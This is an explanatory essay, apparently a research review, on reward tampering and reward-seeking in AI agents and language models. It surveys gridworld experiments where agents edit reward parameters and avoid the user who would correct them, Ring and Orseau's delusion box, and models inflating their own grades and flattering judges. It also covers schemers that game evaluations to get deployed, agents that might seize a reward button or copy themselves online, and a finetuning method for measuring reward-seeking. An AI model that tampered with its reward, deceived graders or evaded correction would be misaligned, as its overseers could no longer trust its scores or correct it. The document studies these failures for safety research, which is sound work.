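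The formal definition isolates the part of a decision's effect that passes through X. Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d, and let U_{X_d} be the total reward if X took that value while the agent's actual decision stayed in place everywhere else. The agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, there is some d for which

E[U_{X_d} | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows].

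When the path is missing, either X_d equals X or the reward doesn't depend on X. In both cases the two sides are equal, which proves the "only if" part of the rule.

For any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers would create an incentive, but a particular system may have different numbers, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists or show how strong it would be. Its conclusions also depend on someone having drawn the right arrows. An engineer who forgets that the robot can reach the camera will leave out that path and wrongly conclude that the robot has no reason to touch it.

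Everitt and colleagues apply the rule to a reward function that can change. The settings Θₜ that determine the implemented reward function become a node in the diagram. Their next value depends on their present value, the intended settings Θ\*, the state and the agent's action. The first action can then affect the next reward in two ways:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The designers want the agent to use only the upper path, but the lower path may give a standard agent an incentive to change the reward function. One exception is a function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, since no change could increase the reward.

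The scorer can also be a person. Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, point out that raters must observe a system's behaviour to judge it, so the behaviour can always influence the rater. For example, a language model might get a higher rating for a summary that sounds credible but leaves out the key points. Developers can give the rater an AI assistant that points out such omissions. This may well make the rater harder to fool, but the model can still affect its reward by influencing the rater, and it now has an incentive to deceive the assistant too.

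### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering in a gridworld, a toy environment of squares in which the agent moves one square at a time and pushes objects by walking into them. There are one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The designers want the diamond in the goal area and the rocks out of it, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The observed reward depends on two parameters:

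Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile, which flips the parameter when the agent steps on it. Another tile represents the user, who sets both parameters to their intended values whenever the agent visits. The parameters start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user and will stay off the parameter tiles, but nothing in the environment enforces either assumption.

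With three objects, it is easy to work out the best result under each setting.

| Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | How the agent gets this setting | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Avoids the user and both parameter tiles | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1 | −1 | Visits the user | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | Flips the diamond parameter and avoids the user | Everything | 3 | −1 |
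| −1 | −1 | Flips the rock parameter and avoids the user | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The rock parameter is already +1, so an optimal standard agent flips the other one to +1 and gathers everything in the goal area. It then observes a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended reward is −1. Changing the parameter earns one more point per step than leaving the settings alone, so the detour is worthwhile in any episode that lasts long enough. The agent also has a good reason to avoid the user afterwards. If the user restored the intended settings while everything was still there, the observed reward would drop from 3 to −1.

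In the table, an agent that stuck to the initial settings would bring in two rocks and leave the diamond, for an intended reward of −2. By the designers' standard, that is worse than tampering. This outcome matters later, in the discussion of agents that protect a wrong reward function.

These figures are for an agent that already knows what the tiles do. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in an earlier version of the environment, where the reward rule depended on a word on the floor that the agent could push, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The rule correctly rewarded diamonds at the start, but there were more rocks than diamonds. The standard agent soon discovered that it could get more reward by pushing the word and then collecting rocks. It observed more reward than a redesigned agent but did much worse at collecting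 diamonds. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect most reinforcement learning algorithms to have the same incentive, with or without a world model, as long as they learn from a reward at each step.

The agent could find this trick by trial and error because the word was nearby and pushing it was harmless. If tampering takes a long series of precise, unrewarded steps, an agent that learns only by trial and error may never discover it. A planner with a good world model could work it out without trying it first.

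### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and change the information it receives. To model this, Everitt and colleagues put an observation Oₜ between the state and the reward, along with settings Θᴼₜ that determine how the relevant facts appear in that observation. The path for tampering is now

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Designers who make the reward function impossible to edit remove the path through Θ₂, but the agent can still get reward by feeding the function false inputs. A self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived. The rule "reward for being at the destination" would be intact, but the car would have no reason to drive any further.

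A second gridworld works on this principle. The agent observes only four squares, above and to the right of it, and the reward function uses the same observation to count the diamonds that appear in the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, a fake diamond covers one of the four squares in its view. The fake stays in the same place in the view as the agent moves. Another tile does the same with fake rocks. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, which doesn't require moving the real diamond.

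Everitt and colleagues define input tampering in terms of the task-relevant facts alone, because a definition based on how the input depends on the whole state of the world would miss cases like a photograph taped in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its picture depends on the whole state just as it did before.

If the agent relies on the same observations as the reward function, tampering with the inputs can also deprive it of information it may need to get further reward. For example, a robot that covers its only camera may be unable to find its charger. This risk gives the agent some reason to keep the observations accurate. If the reward function has a separate camera, like the ceiling camera in the cleaning robot example, the robot can cover that one without blocking its own view.

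### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent with complete control over its inputs. A "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and gives the box a program d. The world produces an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). The initial program passes every observation through unchanged.

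They then asked what four idealised agents would do with the box. All four are variants of the theoretical learner AIXI, and they differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement learner values reward, which is one part of its observation. It programs the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum. Suppose it thinks that the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r̄ if it doesn't use the box. Its average reward from using the box is then at least P. Without the box it gets at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously assumes full reward in a world that has no box. Using the box is therefore better once

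P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For an agent that earns 0.7 by honest work, the confidence threshold is about 0.77. This is an upper limit. An agent that could try the box for one step and then return to work might need far less confidence, as in the earlier calculation about tests.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It gets a one-time value of 1 when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If that series takes 3 steps and actually reaching the goal takes 10, the agent will use the box as soon as it assigns a probability above 1/128 to the box existing. So replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the agent's observations determine whether it has reached the goal.

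The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions of what it will observe next. It has the box produce something completely predictable.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to leave the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence, which seems too optimistic because an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to clean the floor. It may also be vulnerable to random noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated three kinds of knowledge-seeking agent in small mazes. Two of them sought out whatever they could not predict, and they stopped exploring once they found a source of noise.

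The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations when they use the box, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement learner changes only its reward, so it still sees everything else and can go on planning. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. Once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, the agent has nothing left to gain, but it would lose that reward if its code were replaced with a program that set the reward to 0. In a simplified case where this is the only possible change, they argue that the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its code. They present most of these results as informal arguments, not theorems.

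Aslanides also simulated a scaled-down reinforcement learner with access to something like the box. The agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile would alter its sensors so that every later reward read as about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the software could safely handle. The agent could plan only six steps ahead, and it searched normally until the second tile came within that range. Then it went straight to that tile, and afterwards it had no reason to prefer one action over another. Aslanides built the maze to illustrate the argument, so this outcome was expected, but it shows that an agent may behave well only because the opportunity to tamper is still beyond its planning range.

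### Language models that grade themselves

Some methods for training language models have the model judge its own answers. If that judgement sets the reward, the model has something close to a delusion box.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting first prove a lemma about when tampering is the best choice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is less than 1. They assume that a tampering action is available in every state and always gives an expected observed reward of 1, while honest actions give at most r, which is below 1. Tampering is then better than any honest action in every state.

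The proof takes a few lines. An agent that always tampers collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is the most that any agent could get. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does as well as possible gets at most r + γ / (1 − γ). The difference is at least

1 / (1 − γ) − r − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − r,

which is greater than 0. If honest work brings at most 0.7, a single honest step at the start costs the agent at least 0.3, however much it values the future.

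The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Assuming that tampering is always available rules out anyone noticing it and switching the agent off, and the risk of shutdown was one of the things that could make the camera trick not worthwhile. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to see what training actually finds. They used three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

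| Condition | What the model produced | What set the reward | Result in summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external score | Reward and accuracy both about 0.20 |
| Honest | An answer and a grade for it | An external score | Grades about 0.55 above accuracy |
| Self-grade | An answer and a grade for it | The model's own grade | Reward about 0.95, accuracy about 0.05; grades about 0.92 above accuracy |

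The honest and self-grade conditions used the same prompts and differed only in whether the grade set the reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of controlling the reward. In summarisation, controlling the reward widened the gap between grades and accuracy by about 0.37. The other 0.55 was present even when inflated grades brought no reward, and Africa and Ting attribute it to ordinary overconfidence. Part of it may come from how they measured accuracy. They scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words can score poorly.

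The effect was smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. When models graded their own classifications of film reviews, the grades were only about 0.20 too high. In the honest condition, inflation was close to zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper with its grades and still do the task. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, perhaps because nothing in the self-grade condition rewarded correct answers.

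The experiment has two main limits. The models were small by current standards, and Africa and Ting note that larger ones might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. More importantly, the task itself included the tampering action, since the model had to write down the number that served as its reward. Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a high reward more likely, so high grades would have become common even if the model had no representation of what the grades were for. The results show that training will reinforce tampering when a model can set its own reward this directly, but they are only weak evidence about whether reward is the model's goal.

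Other training runs have produced similar behaviour in models that could not simply write down their own reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward depends on an evaluator's answers to questions about a solution. In one run, the model served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy improved at first, but when training continued long past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Giving the evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

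In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), language models trained to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to it produced outputs that praised themselves to a judge model. This is probably better described as gaming than as tampering, because the judge stays intact and receives exactly what the model wrote. To counter it, the paper based part of the reward on a rule-based check of correctness, which praise cannot influence, and hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

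## Whether training makes an agent want reward

A planner such as AIXI is designed to pursue reward, but reward may affect a trained policy only by changing its network's weights, as in CoinRun. The network need not represent reward, so a high score in training doesn't show that the policy is trying to score well.

Some agents fall in between. They plan with a reward predictor learned from experience, so what they pursue depends on which features of the world the predictor uses.

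### How a reward changes a policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people have wrongly applied conclusions about planners to trained policies. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. Turner doesn't expect ordinary training to produce such agents.

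His reason is what a reward does to a network. REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, changes the weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here α is the step size, R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, for instance the critic's estimate. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make action a more likely in state s. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it affects how far the weights move and whether they move forwards or backwards along that direction. The direction itself depends on the action and on how the network arrived at it. If a robot puts rubbish in a bin because it recognises rubbish and heads for the bin, a reward will tend to strengthen both, but nothing in the formula adds a thought about reward.

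Turner first wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of these methods in general. His looser claim now is that training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so gradually shapes how the agent thinks.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it bins some rubbish. Eventually the robot works out that the button triggers its training updates. Turner asks why the robot would then want to press the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but past training has strengthened its responses to rubbish and has not made it want to be updated.

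Training does not make the robot more likely to press the button until it has pressed it once, however large the reward would be. Suppose it chooses the bin 99% of the time and the button 1% of the time. Its policy has one score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. The step size is 0.1 and there is no baseline. A trip to the bin earns a reward of 1 and makes the bin slightly more likely. A press of the button earns 10 and raises the probability of pressing from 1% to about 7%. A second press in a row raises it to 32%, and a third to 65%.

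Turner accepts that an early press would be reinforced in this way, so he advises developers to keep the button away from the agent until it can foresee what pressing would do. He expects that by then, a robot that cares about tidy rooms will see that pressing the button would make it stop caring about them, and will leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which would also be dangerous, though not because the robot wanted reward.

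### Proofs of convergence and the argument from selection

Turner argues that textbook convergence proofs don't show that a real agent must end up pressing the button, even if the button brings the most reward, because the proofs rest on conditions no real system meets. They establish that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the policy with the highest possible reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of every state's value and repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location and draw the agent to the drug. But a robot in the real world can't work through every state, and one that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

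Another argument is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't mainly care about that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything correlated with it. If agents get reward only when they reach a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that try to get reward, reach the goal or reach red things.

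This reply shows that we can't conclude from selection alone that trained agents will want reward. They still might, because "get reward" is among the goals that training favours.

Turner agrees that AIXI would take over its reward channel, but doubts that real training methods approach AIXI as they improve. He also thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects capable agents to have a weaker, secondary interest in it. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO.

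### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Turner revisited the argument in December 2025, partly because people kept asking him whether the shortcuts language models take had refuted it. He thinks they have not, because nearly all of those shortcuts are specification gaming, whereas his essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

He stands by his conceptual claims that reward is not by definition an agent's goal and that reward functions, as engineers use them, don't describe goals. He also still predicts that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal, but he is less confident than he was in 2022.

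The main change is that Turner withdrew an argument about timing because it may not hold for language models. The argument was that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if it took hold early in training, when the agent couldn't yet know what reward was. This seems right for a robot that learns everything from scratch, and perhaps for people, who become attached to their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models learn from an enormous amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning, before they receive any rewards. A model may therefore already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and if those thoughts help it score well, training can strengthen them.

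He gives two further reasons for his lower confidence. The text may teach a model that clever AI systems chase reward, and the model may then imitate them. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

Turner says a system would prove the forecast wrong if it chose reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices between them, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. The system would also have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The forecast is therefore testable but narrow, since a model that thought about its grader in every task but never tried to influence the reward signal would not disprove it.

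### Desires attached to concepts

Turner's essay doesn't cover agents that plan with a world model. Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, considers one that must rely on a learned reward predictor because it can't use the real reward function to score imagined situations.

Byrnes argues that even this agent generally doesn't aim at reward. The predictor scores how desirable concepts in the world model are, such as "eating candy" or "stubbing my toe", and the agent makes plans that lead to the desirable ones. For example, it plans a trip to the sweet shop to get candy, not to get reward.

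A simple learning rule keeps these desires roughly in line with the rewards. Byrnes pictures it as a dim-witted demon that edits the agent's desires. If the agent expected 10 points and got −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The demon doesn't know what the concepts mean or why the reward was low, so it can easily credit or blame the wrong concept.

An agent that understands itself well enough will have a concept of its own reward signal, and the rule can make that concept desirable too. Byrnes distinguishes a weak "wireheading" drive, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, wanting only reward. If wanting reward is roughly the same as wanting to feel good, which he isn't sure of, nearly everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. He expects the same of an agent with this design, because food, friendship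 and other concepts also get credit when a reward arrives.

How much credit the reward signal gets depends on three things. The first is timing. If the rule mostly credits what the agent was thinking about just before the surprise, it favours the sight of the candy over the reward signal, which arrives slightly too late. The second is any built-in bias, or prior, towards certain kinds of concept. Byrnes suspects that parts of the brain favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas. The third is the order in which the agent learned its concepts. Once one concept predicts the reward accurately, the reward no longer surprises the agent, so concepts learned later get no credit for it.

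Timing can also work against the designers. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines that a person presses a button on the wall, where the agent can easily see it, just before each reward. Because the press is easy to notice and always comes first, the agent's learning process credits it for the reward. After a few presses, the agent should want more of them, much as a person comes to want a drug after a few doses. Telling the agent about the button would not be enough, just as hearing about a drug does not make a person addicted. Other sources of reward, such as built-in curiosity, would also have to be too weak to outweigh the button.

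An agent that wants its reward button pressed is hardly safer than one that wants the reward number in its memory. It will work for button presses while it has no better way to get them, and Byrnes expects it to seize the button once it can. He also considers hiding the button from the agent. After the agent sends an email, the developers would pause it, score the email, and have the reward arrive as soon as the agent resumes, so that the credit goes to sending a good email. He still thinks this is a bad plan, and expects such an agent to try to copy itself onto the internet and gain power there.

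Cohen's ideal planner used an experiment to decide between the box and the camera, but the goal learned by the agent that Byrnes describes depends on which event stood out just before the reward.

### The order of learning, worked through

A standard rule from the psychology of learning makes the effect of order exact. The psychologists Rescorla and Wagner published it in 1972 to explain how animals learn to expect food or shocks. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, gives it in this form:

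V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

δ = r − V

wₖ → wₖ + ε δ uₖ

Each uₖ is 1 if cue k is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wₖ is the reward the agent has learned to expect from that cue, V is the total reward it expects, and r is the reward it gets. The prediction error is δ = r − V, and the learning rate ε sets how much of that error is added to the weight of each cue that is present. These weights all change by the same amount.

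Let the cues be two concepts, "candy" and "reward signal", and let eating candy always bring a reward of 1. Suppose the agent learns about candy first, so its weight for candy climbs to 1. Later it discovers that the reward signal inside it accompanies every piece of candy. Both cues are now present, but V = 1 + 0 = 1, so δ = 0 and the weight for the reward signal stays at 0, an effect psychologists call blocking.

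Now suppose the agent has both concepts from the start. With ε = 0.2, the first piece of candy gives an error of 1 and raises both weights to 0.2. The second gives an error of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and raises both to 0.32, and the third raises both to about 0.39. The weights level off at 0.5 each, because their sum then equals the full reward.

The two weights end up equal only if both concepts are equally salient, or noticeable. In *RW1972*, Navarro writes the 1972 rule with a separate learning rate for each cue, which is higher for more salient cues. If both weights start at zero, the reward is split between them in proportion to these rates. Differences in timing or built-in bias can be roughly represented as differences in salience.

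| How the agent learned | Weight of "candy" | Weight of "reward signal" |
|---|---|---|
| Candy first | 1 | 0 |
| Both together, equally salient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both together, candy four times as salient | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Signal first | 0 | 1 |

All four agents predict the reward perfectly as long as candy and signal come together. Braun notes that the rule doesn't separate such cues, since any two weights that add up to 1 do equally well. When the signal comes alone, the agent that learned about candy first expects no reward, while the agent with equal weights expects 0.5. The signal now attracts the second agent, so it has a weak drive for reward. It doesn't yet meet Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because it finds candy without the signal just as attractive.

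The same rule can turn that weak drive into a strong one. Suppose the agent finds a way to trigger the signal without candy and gets a reward of 1. It expected only 0.5, so the weight for the signal rises. The next time candy and the signal occur together, the agent expects more than 1, and both weights fall a little. If both cases keep happening, the weights settle at 1 for the signal and 0 for candy, the only values that predict every reward correctly.

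An agent that learned about candy first has no reason to trigger the reward signal, but it could learn to do so if it accidentally got the signal without the candy. Blocking therefore protects the agent only until such an accident happens.

Turner's original argument about timing corresponds to the first row of the table, with cleaning up rubbish in place of candy. His concession puts language models closer to the rows in which the agent learns about both together, because the models already have a concept of reward when the rewards begin. But a concept doesn't gain weight just because the model knows it, since in the rule a cue that is absent has u = 0 and its weight doesn't change. How much weight the concept gains depends on whether the model is thinking about its grader when the reward arrives, and on how salient that thought is compared with thoughts about the task, which the model also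 understood beforehand.

The rule is only an analogy for language models, which have no list of weights with one entry per concept. Braun calls the rule a gross oversimplification even for animals, and it fails when rewards come long after the cues. Policy-gradient training does have something similar to blocking, though. In REINFORCE, the factor R − b shrinks to zero once the baseline correctly predicts the reward, and after that no line of thought gains strength. In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes limits his conclusions to agents with a brain-like design and says he hasn't thought much about language models.

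*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety group Geodesic, concludes that the solution training finds can depend heavily on the strategies the model tries at the start, because a strategy with an early lead gets used more and so is reinforced more. If so, text that a model read before it received any reward could influence whether it becomes a reward-seeker.

### One habit for many tasks

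Developers train language models on many kinds of tasks. This may favour reward-seeking, because the habit of working out what the grader will reward could help with all of them, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind. Turner mentioned the possibility in 2022, and *Physics of RL* (2026) models it mathematically.

In the model, an agent attempts each task either by reasoning about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach does better becomes more common. Both improve with practice, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win if it works better from the start or improves much faster. With more environments, it can win even if it is much rarer at first, as long as it has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. On logarithmic scales,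 the number of environments needed rises in a nearly straight line as the initial probability of reasoning about reward falls.

A cruder version shows where such a line could come from. Suppose that each success strengthens the approach behind it by 1 unit in that environment. A success that came from reasoning about reward also strengthens that reasoning by 0.1 units in every other environment, while specific skills don't carry over at all. If the agent reasons about reward in a fraction p of its attempts, the two approaches gain strength equally fast in each of N environments when

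p × [1 + 0.1(N − 1)] = 1 − p.

That takes about 980 environments for p = 1% and about 10,000 for p = 0.1%. A habit that starts out ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many environments.

*Physics of RL* reports simulations of its equations but no training of real models. It acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task never helps the agent that reasons about reward. It also defines a reward-seeker broadly, as any model that habitually reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning. Such a model might reason about what a good grader would want and behave very well, so the paper's argument and Turner's forecast could both be correct.

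A commenter on the model pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments, and it isn't reward-seeking. More importantly, "work out what the task requires and do it" seems just as general as "work out what the grader rewards and do it", so variety in the environments alone gives no reason to expect one over the other.

Mistakes in grading are a reason to expect training to favour reward-seeking. If a faulty test accepts a wrong program, an agent that follows the grader can submit that program and collect the reward. An agent that follows the task may work on a correct program and earn no more, or run out of time and earn less. Turner's reply to the argument from selection assumed that the agent gets reward if and only if it reaches the goal. That is not true with an imperfect grader, so training no longer favours seeking reward and doing the task equally. This seems to be the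 best argument that training pushes towards reward-seeking, and it suggests that the push is stronger where graders are easier to fool.

People who design training methods also select among them, keeping those that produce high scores and dropping those that leave an agent stuck on a poor substitute for the goal. Methods that succeed in games with very rare rewards, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, make agents explore more thoroughly, so the agents are more likely to find a button that delivers reward. Repeated selection of this kind might lead the field to methods that produce reward optimisers, even if today's do not.

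Turner doubts that this pressure is strong enough. Designers also want high scores from agents that do the task, so they would reject a method that reliably produced robots with tape over their cameras, even if those robots scored very well. But designers can't reject tampering they don't notice.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

If training favours reward-seeking, it should favour several similar goals for the same reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a family of them. Each is a single, simple goal that applies to every task, and an agent with that goal would do about as well in training as possible.

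| What the agent wants | Why it fits training | Where it would behave differently |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward | Training reinforces what brings this reward | Sets its own reward to the maximum when it can, even if developers will then discard it |
| Return on the current action | With a single reward at the end, it is the same as the reward for the episode | May work against other steps in the same task if their rewards differ |
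| A high score from the grader | The grader's score sets the reward | Misleads the grader, but gains nothing by changing the number afterwards |
| To be the model that gets deployed | Developers deploy models that do well | Gives up reward if taking it would get the model noticed and replaced |

An action's return is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with later rewards discounted, or given less weight. Language models often get a single reward at the end of a task. Without discounting, every action in the task then has the same return, so scores can't be used to tell whether the model's goal covers the whole episode or only the current step. The difference could matter for safety because an agent can hardly take control of anything in one step. A model whose goal covers only the current step would have to rely on its later steps to reward that step for helping.

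Training also can't distinguish these agents from a schemer, a model that wants something else in the long run and scores well only so that developers will keep and deploy it. Redwood Research suggests one reason to expect the simpler goals, which is that a schemer has to remember that reward is only a means, and this extra reasoning may fade if it never affects behaviour in training. A jumble of narrower habits could also score about as well as any of these agents, and so could a well-meaning model in some circumstances. For instance, some developers tell a model during training that shortcuts are allowed, so that a well-meaning model can take them and earn the same reward. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any goal in this family will arise.

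Developers could try to detect a reward-seeker by truthfully offering it full control of its own reward in an isolated computer. In theory, an agent that cares only about its current reward would accept, even though accepting would reveal this. In practice, it might not believe the offer. An agent that wants to be deployed would decline, so the test could not distinguish it from an agent with no interest in reward.

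Developers who catch a reward-seeker and train it until the warning signs disappear may therefore get either a model with better goals or one that aims to be deployed and hides whatever would prevent that. Redwood Research recommends keeping some of the most reliable checks out of training. It warns that even this may not be enough, because changes to training can make a model better at gaming evaluations it has never seen.

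## Experiments on whether language models pursue what their grader rewards

When a grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a language model whose goal is to do what they intend behaves the same as one whose goal is the grader's approval. Both get top scores in training, so the scores don't show which goal a model has. To tell the two apart, experimenters need a case in which the grader rewards something the developers don't intend and the model detects the difference.

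A model's written reasoning gives some clues about what it pursues, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. What it does write can also be ambiguous. Turner points out that a model that writes that some step will get a higher reward could be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AI systems talk in its training text, describing a step towards some other goal, or expressing a real desire for reward.

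### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model does, then changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. The researchers changed the beliefs by finetuning, which means training an already trained model a little further. The training documents were thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as though the grader had a certain preference.

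Most of the preferences concern Python style and have no right answer. A program can build a list with a compact "comprehension" or with an explicit loop, put text in single or double quotes, and either handle errors or stop when one occurs.

Giving the model one new belief would not show whether it is trying to please the grader. If it learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

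Each set of documents therefore also describes a second authority with the opposite preference. This is either the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control that should matter little to a coding model, an invented European law. Højmark and colleagues finetune two copies of the same model, with the preferences swapped in the second copy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they define the result as

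grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and rate_f is how often the model's output has it. In the first copy, the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the alternative, ¬f. In the second copy, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy writes comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and a model that keeps its own style has a gap of zero. Both copies read equally often about both styles, so a general increase in attention to comprehensions cancels out.

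Most comparisons use a second version of the gap, which replaces each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A 10-point rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a 4-point rise from 95% to 99% multiplies them by about 5.

The documents describe what the authorities want but not how AI systems respond, because a model could imitate the described responses. Each copy trains on about 9,200 documents, half about each authority.

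Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be much easier, but a model would probably not believe many of the claims it read there. Many are false and rather silly, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops. A capable model may also recognise the prompt as a test. In one such trial, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. Recent models are good at spotting artificial situations. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic recreations 79% of the time.

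The CoinRun experimenters moved the coin to see whether the agent would follow it. Højmark and colleagues kept the task the same but changed the model's beliefs about how it is rewarded, then checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

Because nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is pursuing, Højmark and colleagues first built three models whose goals they knew. They put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in workspaces where pleasing the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership required different behavior. They instructed it to please one of the three, kept the runs in which it did, and had it rewrite its reasoning to leave out the instruction. Finetuning on these runs produced three models, each trained to please a different party.

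On short Python problems, the method correctly identified the authority each model had been trained to please. For example, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 points when users wanted the opposite. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method was also right about the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over the user on all three.

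Højmark and colleagues blame that model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had taken hold less firmly than the other two kinds of training. This is plausible, but a validation test is less convincing when a wrong answer can be blamed on the test case. The training did shift the gaps towards the user compared with the original model, so the method seems more reliable for showing how a model has changed than which authority it favours overall. A flaw in the documents, such as the ones about the grader being more believable, could also bias every measurement in the same direction, but it would not explain why two versions of a model respond differently to the same documents.

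### What happened during o3's training

The main results compare four checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints come from reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training, so none is the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues finetuned each checkpoint once for each of the 36 combinations of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

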